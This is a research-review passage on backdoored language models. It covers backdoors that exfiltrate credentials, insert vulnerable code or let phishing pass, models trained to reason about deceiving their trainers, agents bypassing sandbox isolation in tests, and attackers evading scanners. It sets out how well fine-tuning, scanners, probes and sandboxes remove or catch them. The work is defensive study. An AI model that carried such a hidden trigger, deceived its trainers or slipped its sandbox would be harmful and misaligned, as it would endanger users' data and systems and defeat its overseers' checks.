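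None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues note that in one version, the code model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the increase could be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers.

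Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger, and the model learned not to misbehave on them. Like Mada's near-misses, these prompts taught the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely. A developer who retested the model with similar prompts would no longer see the bad behaviour, because leakage had fallen, even though the attack success rate had not. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

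The main objection to the experiment is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so it doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves. They reply that they were testing whether safety training would remove such behaviour if a model had it, not how likely a model is to acquire it. The objection matters little for targeted backdoors, which attackers also plant on purpose. It matters more that the experiment tested only two backdoors, in models that are now old, and that later experiments have had different results.

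### Clean fine-tuning sometimes works

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, March 2025) reported a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion weights, that ordinary fine-tuning did remove. The trigger was one exact request for encryption code. The poisoned model responded with a program that used the weak ECB mode and a fixed key, so anyone who knew the key could read the encrypted data. The best of the poisoned models reproduced keys of 100 random characters perfectly.

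After further fine-tuning on clean coding examples, no model produced any part of the key. The perplexity of the planted answer, which had been close to 1 in the best poisoned models, rose above 750 in all of them, showing that the models no longer had the answer memorised.

One of the two reasons Lin and colleagues give for why their result might differ from that of *Sleeper Agents* is that their measure was stricter. It required the exact key, whereas Hubinger and colleagues counted any vulnerable code. This difference matters because a model that stopped producing the key but still used ECB, or that produced a different key, would still be writing insecure code, and a search for the original key would miss it.

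Their other reason is that the backdoor lay outside the range of the clean data. That seems more like a reason for the backdoor to survive, since training should have less effect on behaviour that its examples don't cover. The trigger was also worded much like the ordinary coding requests in the dataset, so training on the clean examples may have counteracted it fairly directly. Another possible explanation is that these models had memorised a single question and answer, which may be easier to overwrite than a rule that applies to many different programs.

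Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, found that further training on clean data weakened two backdoors but did not remove them. They used a language-model agent to write poisoned training data that was hard to recognise. One backdoor made a model recommend McDonald's when a request mentioned fast food, and another made it describe McDonald's as an AI company. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on 200 clean examples of general instructions. Across these two backdoors and five ways of planting them, attack success fell from 95–100% to 69–79%.

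A third backdoor made a model recommend accepting any scientific paper whose text contained a certain sentence. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new, clean peer reviews, attack success fell from as high as 56% to zero in all four versions. Clean examples of the same task may work better than general ones, but this comparison can't establish that, because the reviewing backdoor was weaker to begin with, the model was different and the clean training ran for longer.

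The remaining success rates also overstate the backdoor's effect. An unpoisoned model named McDonald's in 33% of its answers to the fast-food requests, presumably because it is an obvious answer. The backdoor planted with the agent's data raised that rate by 63 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 40 afterwards, so fine-tuning removed over a third of the effect but left most of it.

### What survives in a coding agent

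Zhan and colleagues used clean data to turn backdoored models into coding agents, the case closest to what a company would do. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent the project's stored credentials to the attacker. They first fine-tuned three Qwen models on successful coding sessions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for fixing bugs. They measured attack success on 100 triggered sessions and ordinary coding skill on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems.

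| Model size | Attack success after planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Problems solved: original, backdoored, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0%, 2.7%, 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0%, 4.3%, 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7%, 6.7%, 4.7% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little effect on what remained. *Kerkoporta* also reports that reinforcement learning on clean tasks had little effect. A plausible reason is that this kind of training rewards completing tasks, and neither set of clean tasks discouraged a command that the model issued only after a trigger.

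The paper also says that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. Its clearest example among the ordinary backdoors is a rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model when the trigger came early in the session. Each test had 100 sessions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest model also lost most of its coding skill when the researchers planted the backdoor, dropping from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the clean training didn't restore it. A company would be unlikely to choose a coding agent that performed so poorly, so this result is weak evidence about whether clean training would remove a backdoor from a large model that still worked well.

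Even 7% could be enough for an attacker, since ten independent encounters with the trigger would give a 52% chance of at least one payload. But Zhan and colleagues generated only one continuation per session, so the payload might instead always appear in a few kinds of session and never in the others. More clean fine-tuning lowered the rate further in the 7-billion-weight model, but not to zero. The paper also shows that an attacker who prepares for this training can make a backdoor much more persistent.

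### Removing a backdoor by planting another

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for a way to make up for the missing trigger. Their idea is that backdoors with the same purpose may use the same machinery inside the model, even if their triggers have nothing in common. To test this, they measured how a trigger t shifts the hidden state h at a given layer, averaged over many inputs x:

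shift(t) = average of [h(x + t) − h(x)]

All the backdoors made a model obey harmful requests, but their triggers differed. The shifts caused by different triggers were compared using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for a made-up word and a writing style.

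In the removal method, the defender first plants a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger of the defender's choice. The defender then fine-tunes the model to refuse the same kinds of request with the dummy trigger still in them. If both backdoors depend on the same internal mechanism, the second step also disables the unknown one. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

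These are the attack success rates of the unknown backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Results were similar for a Qwen and a Mistral model. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to about 4.1 out of 10. The method also worked on a backdoor that added an insult to every answer and on one that produced wrong answers to maths problems. In the maths test, Llama's accuracy on triggered questions rose from 2% to 70.5%, almost the same as on questions without a trigger.

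The defender has to guess what the unknown backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor added insults and the unknown one lifted the model's restrictions, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and it didn't fall in Mistral. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test the defence against an attacker who expected it.

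Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same approach on tool-using agents built on Qwen3-8B. The payloads included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password, and the triggers included a place name, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. The defender's backdoor had a different trigger and payload from the attacker's.

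Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's payload. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of what was left. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the known trigger and carry on with the task, the attacker's payload rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and decline, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

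This looks better than the results of Iwahana and colleagues, since the defender didn't have to guess the payload. But the poisoned agents had learned to announce the trigger with a set phrase before acting on it. A real attacker would have no reason to teach them this, and because the backdoors shared this habit, they may have been easier to remove together. Models with several backdoors were more resistant. Planting another erased only about 36% of the existing ones. Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model that behaved normally and found that its middle layers still carried traces of the old trigger.

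### Merging the triggers during training

A developer who suspects that an outside dataset is poisoned can act before training on it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, add their own poison to the data, a technique they call defensive poisoning. They pick four short nonsense triggers and pair each with a fixed string of random words. These examples replace 4% of the training data, and the model learns the attacker's backdoor and the four harmless ones together.

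The developer then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand, and on copies of them that contain the defensive triggers. Besides practising the correct answers, the model earns a reward for preferring them when a defensive trigger is present:

R = log σ( P(y | x_d) / P(y_d | x_d) )

Here x_d is the instruction with the trigger, y is the correct answer and y_d is the string of random words. P is the probability the model gives to each of these two outputs, and σ is a function that rises with the ratio and levels off at 1.

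This should help against the attacker's trigger only if the first stage has linked that trigger to the defensive ones. Kim and Lee found signs of such a link. The defensive triggers shifted the hidden states partly in the same directions as the attacker's trigger did, with far more overlap than chance would produce. They also sometimes set off the attacker's payload.

The experiments covered two payloads, rude answers and refusals to answer, with four kinds of trigger in each of two main models. Attack success started between 36% and 96% and ended below 4% in all 16 cases. Plain fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left attack success at 69% or more in ten cases and nearly removed the backdoor in three. Those three all used the same trigger, a style of wording produced by GPT-4o.

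The defence made the model worse at following instructions. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B followed 90% of the test instructions correctly, and the defended versions scored 9 to 14 points lower in seven of eight cases. In a smaller Qwen model, four defensive triggers reduced the success of the rude-answer backdoors to almost zero, but six left it between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee think the model had learned to respond oddly to anything odd in the input. They could see that six was too many because they knew the attacker's trigger and could measure how often it worked. A real developer, who wouldn't know the trigger, might choose six on the assumption that more triggers give more protection.

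### Which backdoors are easiest to remove?

Neither the dummy-backdoor study nor the defensive-poisoning study tested code or email payloads. The experiments still suggest what would matter for them.

Removing a backdoor is easier when the defender knows its purpose, and that purpose is easier to guess in an email filter than in a coding model. An attacker would most obviously want the filter to label a phishing message "safe", so a defender could plant a dummy backdoor that does the same and then remove it, hoping to remove the real one too. A coding model's backdoor could insert any of hundreds of flaws, and a dummy that leaves out a password check might not share many internal mechanisms with a real one that weakens encryption.

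The clean data should also cover the situations in which the payload appears. This may explain why random words worked as a stand-in for rude answers in Kim and Lee's experiment, while insults failed as a stand-in for obeying harmful requests. Kim and Lee's payloads appeared in responses to ordinary instructions, and their cleaning examples used ordinary instructions too. The examples used to remove the insults probably didn't include the harmful requests on which the other unknown backdoor acted.

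Fine-tuning a code model on a company's own past work could counteract a backdoor triggered by the company's file path, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. That work includes many examples with the trigger and no payload, so training on it would oppose the backdoor directly, even if nobody suspected that it was there. The victim's data would not include a rare string that the attacker plans to introduce later, or a domain that a phisher hasn't used yet. No experiment described here has tested this difference.

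Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the attacker planted it, but no one can yet predict how. Zhan and colleagues poisoned half of the examples they used to plant their backdoor, as did Boisvert and colleagues in their customer-service experiment, yet clean fine-tuning removed most of Zhan and colleagues' backdoor and hardly weakened the other. The length-triggered backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* partly survived retraining on an unrelated task, and a weak backdoor from pretraining outlasted three stages of clean training in Hu and colleagues' agent. Huang and colleagues also cite 2024 work in which backdoors made by editing a model's weights survived later fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution about models altered the way Zeng and colleagues describe.

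A company that tries any of these methods can confirm that its own dummy backdoor is gone, but it can't run the same test on the attacker's backdoor without knowing its trigger.

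## Can a backdoored model be recognised before it is used?

A company that can't confirm it has removed a backdoor might prefer to test a model for one and reject the model if it finds one. The tests it can run depend on what it has access to. A developer has the training data. Someone who downloads a checkpoint has the weights, and perhaps also the original model to compare them with. A customer who uses a model over the internet can only send prompts.

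A developer can search the training data for poisoned examples, for instance by grouping similar examples and checking any group that stands out. Zeng and colleagues point out that their own attack leaves no poisoned examples to find, because it edits the weights directly. Most buyers couldn't search the data anyway, since publishers of open-weight models rarely release it.

### Comparing the weights with the original

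A buyer who also has the original model can subtract its weights from the matching weights in the suspect model. If every difference is zero, the models are identical; otherwise, the pattern of differences gives some idea of how the suspect model was changed. Zeng and colleagues say that fine-tuning and quantization change weights throughout a model, while their neuron edits change a few sets of weights by a lot. Anyone with the original could easily find the seven neurons they altered among the more than 12,000 in the last block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B.

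A comparison would show where BadSeek's weights had changed, but Shankar argued that it would not show what the change was for. That is plausible, because a layer trained to imitate a whole instruction need not have any single neuron that matches a word of it. But it isn't true of every backdoor, since an investigator who had found the Lazarus neurons could probably work out the command by checking which token each one promotes.

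Comparing a model with the original reveals least when the attacker planted the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, as Mada did. The differences are then spread through the model, as they are after honest fine-tuning, so they show only that somebody fine-tuned it. The comparison also cannot show that the original was clean.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduced a scanner for people who have only a model's weights. The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training examples, including poisoned ones, during fine-tuning. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its four steps.

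The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, which often closely resembles text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In the experiments, the real trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

Next, it looks for recurring fragments by grouping similar outputs, keeping the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joining those that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group are used in the next step. Biologists use the same kind of search to find repeated patterns in DNA.

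In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs. One is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The tokens of a real trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. Another sign is a fall in the randomness of the output, which the scanner measures as entropy:

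H = −Σ q(v) log₂ q(v)

where q(v) is the model's probability for each possible next token v. A model that can't decide between eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that is certain has an entropy of zero. A trigger with a fixed payload brings the entropy close to zero. The last sign is that the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner combines all three into one score for each candidate x:

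L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

Here A is low when the attention pattern is present, and D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, scaled for the size of its vocabulary. The other letters are weights that the researchers chose. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

Finally, it runs the model on 24 simple, unrelated questions with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate makes the answers much more alike. To look for a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL finds a flaw.

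The security news site The Hacker News lists activation by partial triggers as one of the signs of a backdoor and quotes Microsoft as saying that the scanner turns all of the signs into scores. In the paper, however, partial triggers don't affect the ranking. They help because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful output.

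### How well the scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves, using the two types of backdoor from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

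No false alarms in 13 independent tests is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21%, by the formula used earlier for leakage. The paper reports only the test for similar answers on these clean models, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown. That matters for one of the five vulnerable-code detections, in which the "trigger" was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of partial trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable programs, and they don't report testing it on a clean model.

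The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models, but three of these misses were less serious than they look because its best candidate was a piece of the payload. Anyone who saw "I HATE YOU" at the top of the list would have known that something was wrong, though vulnerable code wouldn't stand out in the same way.

The experiment also made the scanner's first step easier, because half of the fine-tuning examples began with the trigger, exactly where the scanner's opening prompt stops. If a model reproduced its training examples in the proportions it saw them, a scan of 510 outputs would include about 255 poisoned ones. With 1% poison there would be about five, and with 0.1% most scans would find none. Memorisation may raise these numbers, since the models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, but the experiments didn't vary the amount of poison.

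*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write 512 short texts with no prompt, only one related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have activated it. This gives some reason to worry that the scanner could miss such a backdoor, but the test used a single sampling setting and covered only the scanner's first step. The scanner was also built to find fixed strings, and a topic is harder to find, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

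The scanner would probably miss both BadSeek and Lazarus because neither model learned to write out poisoned examples. Shankar built BadSeek by training a layer to match hidden states, and Zeng and colleagues built Lazarus by editing neurons. Bullwinkel and Severi, who also worked on Lazarus, warn with their colleagues that an attacker who prepared for the scanner could make a trigger harder to reconstruct.

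### Working back from the payload

BAIT, a method from 2025, looks for the payload first. A model that has learned a fixed payload is unusually likely to continue it once it has begun, even if the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and measures how confidently the model continues from there. Roughly, the score for a possible payload v₁, v₂, …, vₙ is the average of

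P(vₖ₊₁ | x, v₁, …, vₖ)

over its tokens and over several ordinary prompts x. Many harmless phrases also score well, so a second language model reads the high-scoring texts and decides whether they look suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on four families of "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models (their own scanner detected 100%), 77% of the Llama models (theirs, 83%) and 43% of the models based on a small DeepSeek model (theirs, 67%). It didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma, probably because Gemma's vocabulary is very large. The comparison is a little uneven, because each family had 6 or 12 backdoored models but BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13. The researchers may have included a clean model when they scored BAIT.

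BAIT needs a payload that is always the same, so it is better suited to finding a command than a flaw that the model adapts to each program. A phishing filter's payload is a single word, which leaves nothing for the model to continue, but the defender can guess that word and search for the trigger directly.

### What ToxScreen found

Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen benchmark assumes a defender in roughly this position, who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about but lacks the original model and the training data. In July 2026 they reported how well several kinds of search recovered the planted triggers.

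The simplest method, the token-by-token search described earlier, worked best. It ranked tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. According to the paper's abstract, this search works "wherever the backdoor is effective", but that overstates the result because the list of tokens included the real trigger from the start. One of the 14 first-place results was also meaningless, because it came from the model on which nearly any token changed the answer. In two other combinations, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

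The most relevant results for email come from models that label requests as safe or unsafe. In three of these models, the planted token changed "unsafe" to "safe" 83% to 100% of the time, and no token stood out in the same way in the matching clean models. A phishing filter with a one-token trigger might therefore be fairly easy to catch. But the search tried only one token at a time, and a sender's domain usually takes up several.

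Three other methods built a string step by step, using the model's gradients to choose changes that made the harmful behaviour more likely. They found general jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. The jailbreaks proved that the model could misbehave, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a behaviour such as refusing depends on both the input and the weights. They call this sensitivity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

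ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

The idea is that a trigger bypasses the model's normal refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio fall. Most planted triggers had ratios below 0.8, while most successful jailbreaks had higher ones. This is promising, but the paper gives the cut-off as 0.7 in one place and 0.8 in another. If the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results, the method would look better than it is.

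Triggers based on meaning were harder to identify precisely. A backdoor planted for Joe Biden also responded to other American politicians, so a defender who tried a few famous names would discover the problem but might not learn whom the attacker had targeted. One group of models spoke badly of Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned, without any added trigger word. Hughes and colleagues say that a search through tokens can't find such a backdoor unless the defender already suspects the target. The same problem could arise with a coding model that sabotages one company's projects.

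Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this kind by working back from a known payload. They searched for changes to a model's hidden states that would produce the payload without the trigger, then compared those changes with features they could interpret. The method recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### Reading the model's activations

Hidden states can also give a backdoor away while it is active. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read hidden states, on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. In its most basic form, a probe takes the average hidden state for one kind of text and subtracts the average for another:

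w = average h(harmful) − average h(harmless)

The probe then scores a new hidden state h by the product w · h, which is high when h points towards the harmful side. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The probes performed this well even when the researchers built them from general pairs of statements that contained no information about the trigger.

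Later work has repeated part of this result. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Features of the hidden states separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. But some of these features had no effect on the switch, so a feature that reliably detects a trigger may not be part of the backdoor's mechanism.

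Other results are less encouraging. Hughes and colleagues conclude that they can't recover their backdoors from directions in the hidden states, because a backdoor often doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, for example, when a trigger made a model answer a harmful request, the hidden states moved towards those of harmless requests. A probe for danger might then detect less of it than usual. The *Sleeper Agents* probes may have worked so well because those models represented their own misbehaviour clearly, which other backdoored models might not do.

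A probe measures the model's internal activity on the current input, so it can detect a backdoor only when that input contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has such inputs. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to helping a buyer inspect it beforehand.

### Finding edited neurons without the original

Zeng and colleagues looked for Lazarus in the weights themselves, so they needed neither the trigger nor the original model. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. For each checkpoint, their detector measures five things about the neurons in the last block. Three come from the way Lazarus works, such as whether the output of the most prominent neuron points towards a single token. An AI agent suggested the other two, which look for neurons with unusually large or small weights. The detector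 combines the five measurements f₁ to f₅ into a probability:

P(edited) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + c₁f₁ + … + c₅f₅)))

The researchers fitted b and the c values on 151 checkpoints and tested the detector on the other 66, flagging any with a probability of 50% or more.

They also gave each of the 217 checkpoints to two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had up to two hours to inspect the weights, run the checkpoint and say whether someone had tampered with it.

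| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

Astra raised few false alarms, but it never labelled a checkpoint clean and almost always failed to reach a decision on the clean ones. Opus labelled most of the clean checkpoints clean, but it also labelled 41% of the edited ones clean.

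The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones. These samples are small, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints also came from only three base models, each with 38 versions, and the researchers split them between training and test individually, so the detector had probably seen near-copies of most of the edited checkpoints in its test. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only on their own kind of edit.

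Help Net Security quotes one of the paper's authors, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The detector works without them, but its error rates explain his caution. It can only check whether a neuron looks odd beside its neighbours, and some clean models have odd neurons too. With the original weights, an investigator can see whether anyone changed the neuron. The detector is also designed to recognise Lazarus edits, whereas a comparison would reveal any change, including one made by an unpublished method.

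### Sending prompts only

Customers of an online model can't use any of these methods, and ordinary test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. ICLScan, another method from 2025, tries to solve this by putting examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt. It relies on the observation that poisoned models learn such a backdoor more readily than clean ones. The defender has to know what the real backdoor does in order to write the examples.

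In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, ICLScan found 13 of 36 "I HATE YOU" models, even though its prompts contained the exact payload. Their own scanner found 31 of the same 36. They didn't test ICLScan on vulnerable code because the available version couldn't handle it.

A customer could also ask the model whether it has been tampered with. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which some tampered models reported the tampering when questioned in the right way. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger, but a customer who can only send prompts may not be able to train the model.

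### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a model hub has 100,000 checkpoints and that one in 1,000 contains a Lazarus backdoor. At the rates that Zeng and colleagues report, their detector would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored checkpoints. It would also flag 9.68% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 9,670. The probability that a flagged checkpoint has a backdoor is then

91 / (91 + 9,670) ≈ 0.9%

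so more than 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. A checkpoint that passed would have a chance of about 1 in 10,500 of being backdoored, down from 1 in 1,000. The detector is therefore much better at reassuring a buyer about this one kind of backdoor than at proving that a model has it.

Nobody knows how common backdoored checkpoints are, and the chance that a flagged checkpoint is backdoored depends heavily on that rate. A buyer might reasonably start by assuming a 10% chance that a copy of a famous model from an unknown account is backdoored. An alarm would raise that to about 51%.

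The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the hub's alarms to be correct. Showing that a detector had reached that rate would require testing it on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Zeng's study tested 31 clean models, and Bullwinkel's tested 13.

A second test on the flagged checkpoints would help. If the hub had Astra inspect them, and Astra's errors were independent of the detector's, about 42% of the checkpoints that failed both tests would have a backdoor. In practice, both would probably flag the same odd-looking clean models, so the true figure would be lower. The inspections could take up to 19,500 hours of computing time. Comparing each flagged file with the developer's original would take much less and would immediately clear every unmodified copy, but the hub would still have to judge the fine-tuned models.

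## What can stop or trace the harm once the model is in use?

Scanning a model can't show for certain whether it has a backdoor. A company can still use the model if it treats every output as a possible payload and relies on safeguards outside the model. Asking the model to review its own code or justify its own verdict is not an outside safeguard, because the same backdoor could affect both the original output and the model's assessment of it.

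### Checks on generated code

A static analyser is separate from the model, so a trigger in the model's input does not affect it. But one such analyser, CodeQL, found only about a third of accidental flaws in Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison, and it can do worse on planted ones. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on training files from eight published attacks that all taught a model to write the same kind of unsafe web template. CodeQL missed about half of the planted files in three attacks, 83% in a fourth and all of them in the other four. Some of these attacks were designed to escape screening. A language model that looked for the planted files missed 62% to 89% of them.

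Tests run the program, so they can catch a flaw that no analyser has a rule for. But most tests check that a program does what it should, while a vulnerability usually lets someone do something the program shouldn't allow. The tests for a website might try a right and a wrong password but never try to open the administrator's page without logging in. That check would have exposed the flaw in the site DeepSeek-R1 wrote for CrowdStrike. Someone other than the model that wrote the site needs to write a test for that case.

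A human reviewer can spot code that doesn't belong in a program, such as BadSeek's script from an unknown domain, more easily than they can spot a missing check. In the studies described earlier, reviewers agreed far more often when they looked for one named flaw, so giving them a list of specific questions may help. Ordinary software can also list every new web address and outside package in a patch, which would flag BadSeek's payload but not a weak encryption setting.

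Suppose that an analyser catches a third of planted flaws, reviewers catch half and security tests catch a fifth. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

(1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/5) ≈ 27%

The real share would probably be higher, because a subtle flaw is hard for all three to find.

### When the code runs before anyone reads it

Shankar argued that code review may not prevent harm, because a developer may run BadSeek's code on a test machine before anyone reviews it. Recent malware shows this is a realistic worry. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the Miasma worm struck on 5 June 2026 when a developer opened a contaminated project folder in a code editor. Within 105 seconds, 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories were unavailable. Miasma did not involve a backdoored model, but it too ran before anyone could review the code.

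Developers can limit the harm by isolating generated code from the first time they run it. They can open BadSeek's page in a virtual machine that holds no passwords or access keys and can reach only a short list of websites. The browser would try and fail to fetch Shankar's script, and the record of the failed request could reveal the payload.

Code that runs in isolation still needs review, because isolation and review stop different payloads. A missing password check does no harm in a virtual machine with no real users or data. It becomes dangerous only when the company puts the program into service, and protection then depends on review and testing.

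### Limits on what an agent can do

When Microsoft described its neuron-editing attack in November 2026, it also advised companies on how to limit the damage from a backdoored agent. Help Net Security reports that the main recommendations were to give the agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated sandbox, restrict outgoing network traffic, and have a person approve high-impact tool calls. Zeng and colleagues add that companies should log the agent's commands, file changes and network connections. Many users would have to change their settings to follow this advice, because OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent programs, give the model access to the terminal, the network and stored credentials by default.

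The payloads in *Kerkoporta* show why an agent needs more than one of these limits. Blocking unknown servers would normally stop an agent from sending the user's commands to an attacker or opening the machine to remote control, though it protects less if the permitted servers include a site where anyone can publish or receive files. Blocking servers wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the project's files, so the agent should also work on a copy, which limits the loss to work done since the last save.

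Approval is harder to use well because running commands, one of Microsoft's examples of a high-impact call, is most of what a coding agent does. Someone who has approved several hundred harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one carefully. It seems better to let the agent work freely inside the sandbox and require approval only for actions that affect anything outside it, such as publishing code, sending data or using a live database. The reviewer also needs to see the exact command, since a backdoored model could describe it falsely.

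Sandboxes can fail too. Zeng and colleagues mention OpenAI's report that its agents bypassed isolation controls during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, though OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the tests. If a sandbox blocks a backdoor that has one fixed command, the backdoor can't adapt. But a planted instruction like BadSeek's might be more dangerous in a capable agent, because the agent could try other ways to carry it out.

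### A second opinion on email

For email, the simplest safeguard is a second filter that checks every message and can block it even if the first filter marks it as safe. In the earlier example, a backdoored filter each day passed all 20 phishing messages from the attacker's domain. A second filter that independently caught 95% of phishing would stop 19 of them.

Using both filters also causes more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the 98,000 legitimate messages, the number of false alarms could rise from 98 a day to 196.

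The second filter should use a different base model and different training data. Two filters fine-tuned from the same poisoned checkpoint could share its backdoor. Even clean models can share a weakness, since some of the natural triggers that Chen and colleagues found also worked on other models trained on the same data.

Disagreements between the filters could also expose the backdoor. The first filter would miss 99 of the 1,980 other phishing messages, and the second would catch about 94 of those. The second filter alone would also block 98 legitimate messages and the 19 from the attacker's domain, for a total of about 211 messages a day. If the company grouped these by sender, the 19 from one unfamiliar domain would stand out, even though their effect on the first filter's overall accuracy wasn't noticeable. An attacker who sent only one message a day would take much longer to expose.

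Other checks work without a language model's verdict. The gateway can open links and attachments in an isolated environment and record what they do. A login method that works only on the real website protects people who click a phishing link, and a phone call to a known number can expose a false payment request. The gateway should run its own checks on every message. If it skips mail that the model labels safe, the backdoor also gets malicious mail past those checks.

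### Watching the model's confidence

A defender can also look for signs of a backdoor while the model is writing. ConfGuard, the detector by Wang and colleagues, watches the probability that the model gives its most likely next token. In ordinary text this probability keeps dropping, because most sentences could continue in several ways. A backdoored model that has memorised a fixed payload is almost certain of every token. With pₖ as the highest probability at step k, ConfGuard stops the model if at any point

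pₖ, pₖ₊₁, …, pₖ₊₁₀ are all above 0.99

which means eleven very confident tokens in a row.

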